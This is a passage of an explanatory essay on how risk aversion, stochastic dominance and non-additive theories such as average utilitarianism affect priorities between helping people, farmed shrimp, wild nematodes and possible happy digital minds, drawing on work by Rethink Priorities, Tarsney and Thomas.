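Rethink Priorities has studied how attitudes to risk affect the choice between helping people and helping animals that may not be sentient. According to its *Causes and uncertainty*, one kind of risk aversion makes us more inclined to help insects, while two others make us less inclined. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck identifies the three as aversion to bad outcomes, to making no difference and to unclear probabilities.

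The earlier example of 100 million farmed shrimp shows why they disagree. The shrimp project has a 10% chance of preventing a million units of suffering, which gives it a higher expected value than a project certain to prevent 40,000 units in people.

- **Aversion to bad outcomes.** Without the project, there is a 10% chance that the world contains a million units of shrimp suffering. With r(p) = p², removing that risk is worth 190,000 units, so the case for the shrimp gets stronger.
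- **Aversion to making no difference.** Here r applies to what the donor achieves, not to how the world turns out. A 10% chance of achieving a million units is worth only 10,000, so the people come first.
- **Aversion to unclear probabilities.** If the evidence allows any chance of sentience from 1% to 30%, a very cautious donor might go by the lowest. The project is then worth 10,000 units, and again the people come first.

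Likewise, someone who wants to avoid terrible worlds has more reason to work on digital suffering than expected value implies, while someone who wants to be confident of achieving something has less.

The digital term can still be large when probabilities are unclear. Buchak discusses a rule called α-maximin, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values that the evidence allows. Suppose p could be anything from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴. The digital term then ranges from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁶, and giving 99% of the weight to the lowest value still yields 10²⁴. The biological term would be larger only if the highest value got less than a trillionth of the weight.

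Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* finds that campaigns to free hens from cages are cost-effective under nearly all the reasonable types and levels of risk aversion it considers. The comparison counts only direct effects, so it excludes any change in the number of soil animals.

Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* extends the three attitudes to wild animals. It warns that people who don't know what risk aversion recommends may do nothing. Risk aversion does sometimes recommend doing nothing. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nematodes have bad lives and a 40% chance that they have good lives to the same degree. Reducing their numbers then has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If we weight probabilities with r(p) = p² and apply this to the difference made, reducing their numbers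 is worth −1 + 0.36 × 2 = −0.28 and increasing them is worth −0.68. Leaving them alone is worth 0, so it is the best option.

### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance, which Russell used against Separability, compares prospects by their chances of reaching each level of value. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin. One pays $1 for heads and the other pays $2 for tails. The tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it dominates the heads ticket because it gives the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of at least $2.

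Almost everyone agrees that we shouldn't choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that this is the only requirement, so any option that isn't dominated is permissible. This looks far too weak, because it seems to allow someone to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

Tarsney answers that we are also uncertain how much value the world contains apart from our choice, and that this uncertainty creates new cases of dominance. Suppose an act has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. By itself, it doesn't dominate doing nothing. Now suppose there is also an unknown amount of welfare elsewhere, and consider the chance that the world's total reaches any given target.

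The act raises total welfare to the target if it succeeds and welfare elsewhere is within two units below the target. It drops total welfare below the target if it fails and welfare elsewhere is less than one unit above the target. If our uncertainty is spread widely enough, nearby totals are almost equally likely, so welfare elsewhere is about twice as likely to fall in the two-unit range below the target as in the one-unit range above it. The act therefore raises the chance of reaching every target, so it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

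This works only if the probability of extreme totals falls no faster than exponentially, meaning by at most some constant factor with each extra unit. A bell curve falls faster than that, so it does not meet the condition.

In ordinary choices, even modest background uncertainty can bring stochastic dominance close to expected value. Tarsney assumes 95% confidence that the background total is within 500 lives of zero. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving two people. Expected value favours it if that smaller chance is above 25%, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if the chance is above about 25.2%. For long shots, dominance requires a much higher chance than expected value does. If the act could save 2,000 people instead, expected value favours it above a chance of 0.025%, but it dominates only above about 0.3%.

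### Where dominance stops

Suppose we can either save one life for certain or take a tiny chance of an astronomical gain. The long shot stochastically dominates only if its probability is above roughly one divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. Tarsney measures this spread by the width of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the true total, and thinks it should be at least a billion lives. With a spread of a billion lives, the long shot's probability must be above about one in a billion. If it is lower, we may take either option.

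This limit isn't a discounting threshold like Buffon's. It applies to the combined chance of success, so dividing an outcome into smaller ones makes no difference, and it changes with the amount at stake. In the worked example, suppose someone can give up the whole biological term of 10¹⁴ for a chance of 10³⁰ happy digital minds. If the background uncertainty has exponential tails, the limits are roughly:

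| Spread of the background total | Chance needed for the gamble to dominate |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 in a million |
| 10²⁶ | 1 in a trillion |
| 10³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

At a probability of one in a trillion, the gamble dominates only if the spread exceeds about 10²⁶. As the spread grows, the probability limit approaches the break-even probability of the basic sum.

Bounded value and risk weighting with r(p) = p² both respect stochastic dominance, so someone who holds either theory must also avoid dominated options. If their uncertainty about value beyond Earth is spread widely enough, the gamble dominates and they must accept it too. The earlier calculations, which shrank the digital term to almost nothing, left out everything beyond Earth.

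The argument requires the background total to be independent of whether the gamble pays off, which is doubtful for digital minds. If computers can be conscious here, they can be conscious everywhere, and distant civilisations may already contain vast numbers of happy digital minds. Suppose the gamble can pay off only in a universe whose total is already above 10⁴⁰. The gamble then can't raise the chance that the total reaches any level below 10⁴⁰, whereas the sure gain of 10¹⁴ can, so the gamble doesn't stochastically dominate the sure gain.

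### Theories that don't add up welfare

Large background populations also matter to people who reject totalism. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) considers ten billion people with one unit of welfare each. Average utilitarianism ranks raising them all to two units above creating any number of new people with 1.5 units, while total utilitarianism ranks creating the new people higher if there are enough of them.

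Now add Z lives that exist whatever we do, with average welfare c. Creating n lives with welfare w changes the average by

n(w − c) / (Z + n)

If Z is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − c)/Z, so twice as many new lives make roughly twice as much difference, as they would under an additive theory. Average utilitarianism then comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a fixed level, in this case c.

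Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for theories on which extra lives have diminishing value, and for many theories that care about equality. One exception is a theory that gives people less weight the better off they are relative to others, with the weight shrinking towards zero. On that theory, when the background population is large, adding one excellent life can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives makes up for it.

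They also calculate what share of its welfare the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one in a billion. The catastrophe would stop 10¹⁷ future people from existing, and its chance starts at 50%. They assume that there are 10¹⁰ people now, that the future people would be twice as well off, and that the background lives are neutral on average. The table gives the results.

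| Theory | Background lives | Sacrifice worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | none | 0.0000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | any | 2% |

With 10¹³ background lives, the future matters 2,000 times as much as it would with none, even though future lives still far outnumber background ones. So a background population can greatly change an averaging theory's priorities even when it is too small to make the theory agree fully with an additive one.

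### Whether Earth's organisms are enough

Earth's past animals may be enough for the future of 10¹⁷ people. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past 500 million years. The 10¹³ in the table includes only mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons.

The worked example needs many more background lives. Suppose there are Z of them and they are neutral on average. Under average utilitarianism, the 10¹⁴ units of welfare in existing organisms raise the average by about 10¹⁴/Z, and the one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ happy minds raises the expected average by at most 10⁻¹². The digital effect is larger only if Z is above about 10²⁶. With 5 × 10²⁰ past vertebrates in the background, the biological effect is about 170,000 times larger.

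Counting soil nematodes could reverse this. If they had been as numerous as today throughout the past 500 million years, with one new generation a year, about 2.5 × 10²⁹ would have lived. The digital side would then be about 2,000 times the biological one, not far from the 10,000 of the basic sum. But this counts each worm as a full member of the population. If we weight nematodes by their neuron count relative to humans, their total drops to about 10²¹, and the biological side is again larger.

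Earth's organisms give less support to the dominance argument, because it depends on uncertainty about total welfare rather than on the number of lives. The earlier estimate for all organisms was about 10¹² human-life-equivalents a year in absolute value, or 5 × 10²⁰ over 500 million years. Even the highest nematode estimate gives only about 2 × 10²⁵. Uncertainty about whether those lives were good or bad could therefore justify giving up one human life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ happy minds, but not giving up the whole biological term. Earth's total welfare is also bounded above and below, so it can't by itself produce the long tails that strict dominance requires.

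Tarsney gets those tails from the size of the universe, which has no known upper limit. On one prior that cosmologists use for finite universes, the chance that the volume exceeds V falls in proportion to V^(−2/3), much more slowly than an exponential. Someone who doubts this prior but gives it some credence still gets long tails, because the longest-tailed distribution in a mixture accounts for most of the probability of very large values. If the universe is infinite, the argument requires a way to compare infinite totals, which Tarsney doesn't provide.

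Tarsney and Thomas add that the whole universe is at least about 150 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. Their populations could far exceed anything we might create. Tarsney and Thomas call this hypothesis "entirely speculative" and are much more confident in the counts of past animals.

A defender of average utilitarianism could exclude these lives by averaging only over beings whom our choices could affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of improving the world as a whole. It can also give people with the same theory and information conflicting aims, because people living at different times average over different populations. Even then, about 10¹⁴ wild vertebrates will live in the next century whatever most of us choose, though this is far fewer than the 10²⁶ lives the worked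 example requires.

If distant civilisations make up most of the background, average utilitarianism might count happy digital minds as a loss. If lives elsewhere average two human-life-equivalents, adding 10³⁰ minds with one each would lower the average, so the digital term would be negative even though each of those minds would have a good life.
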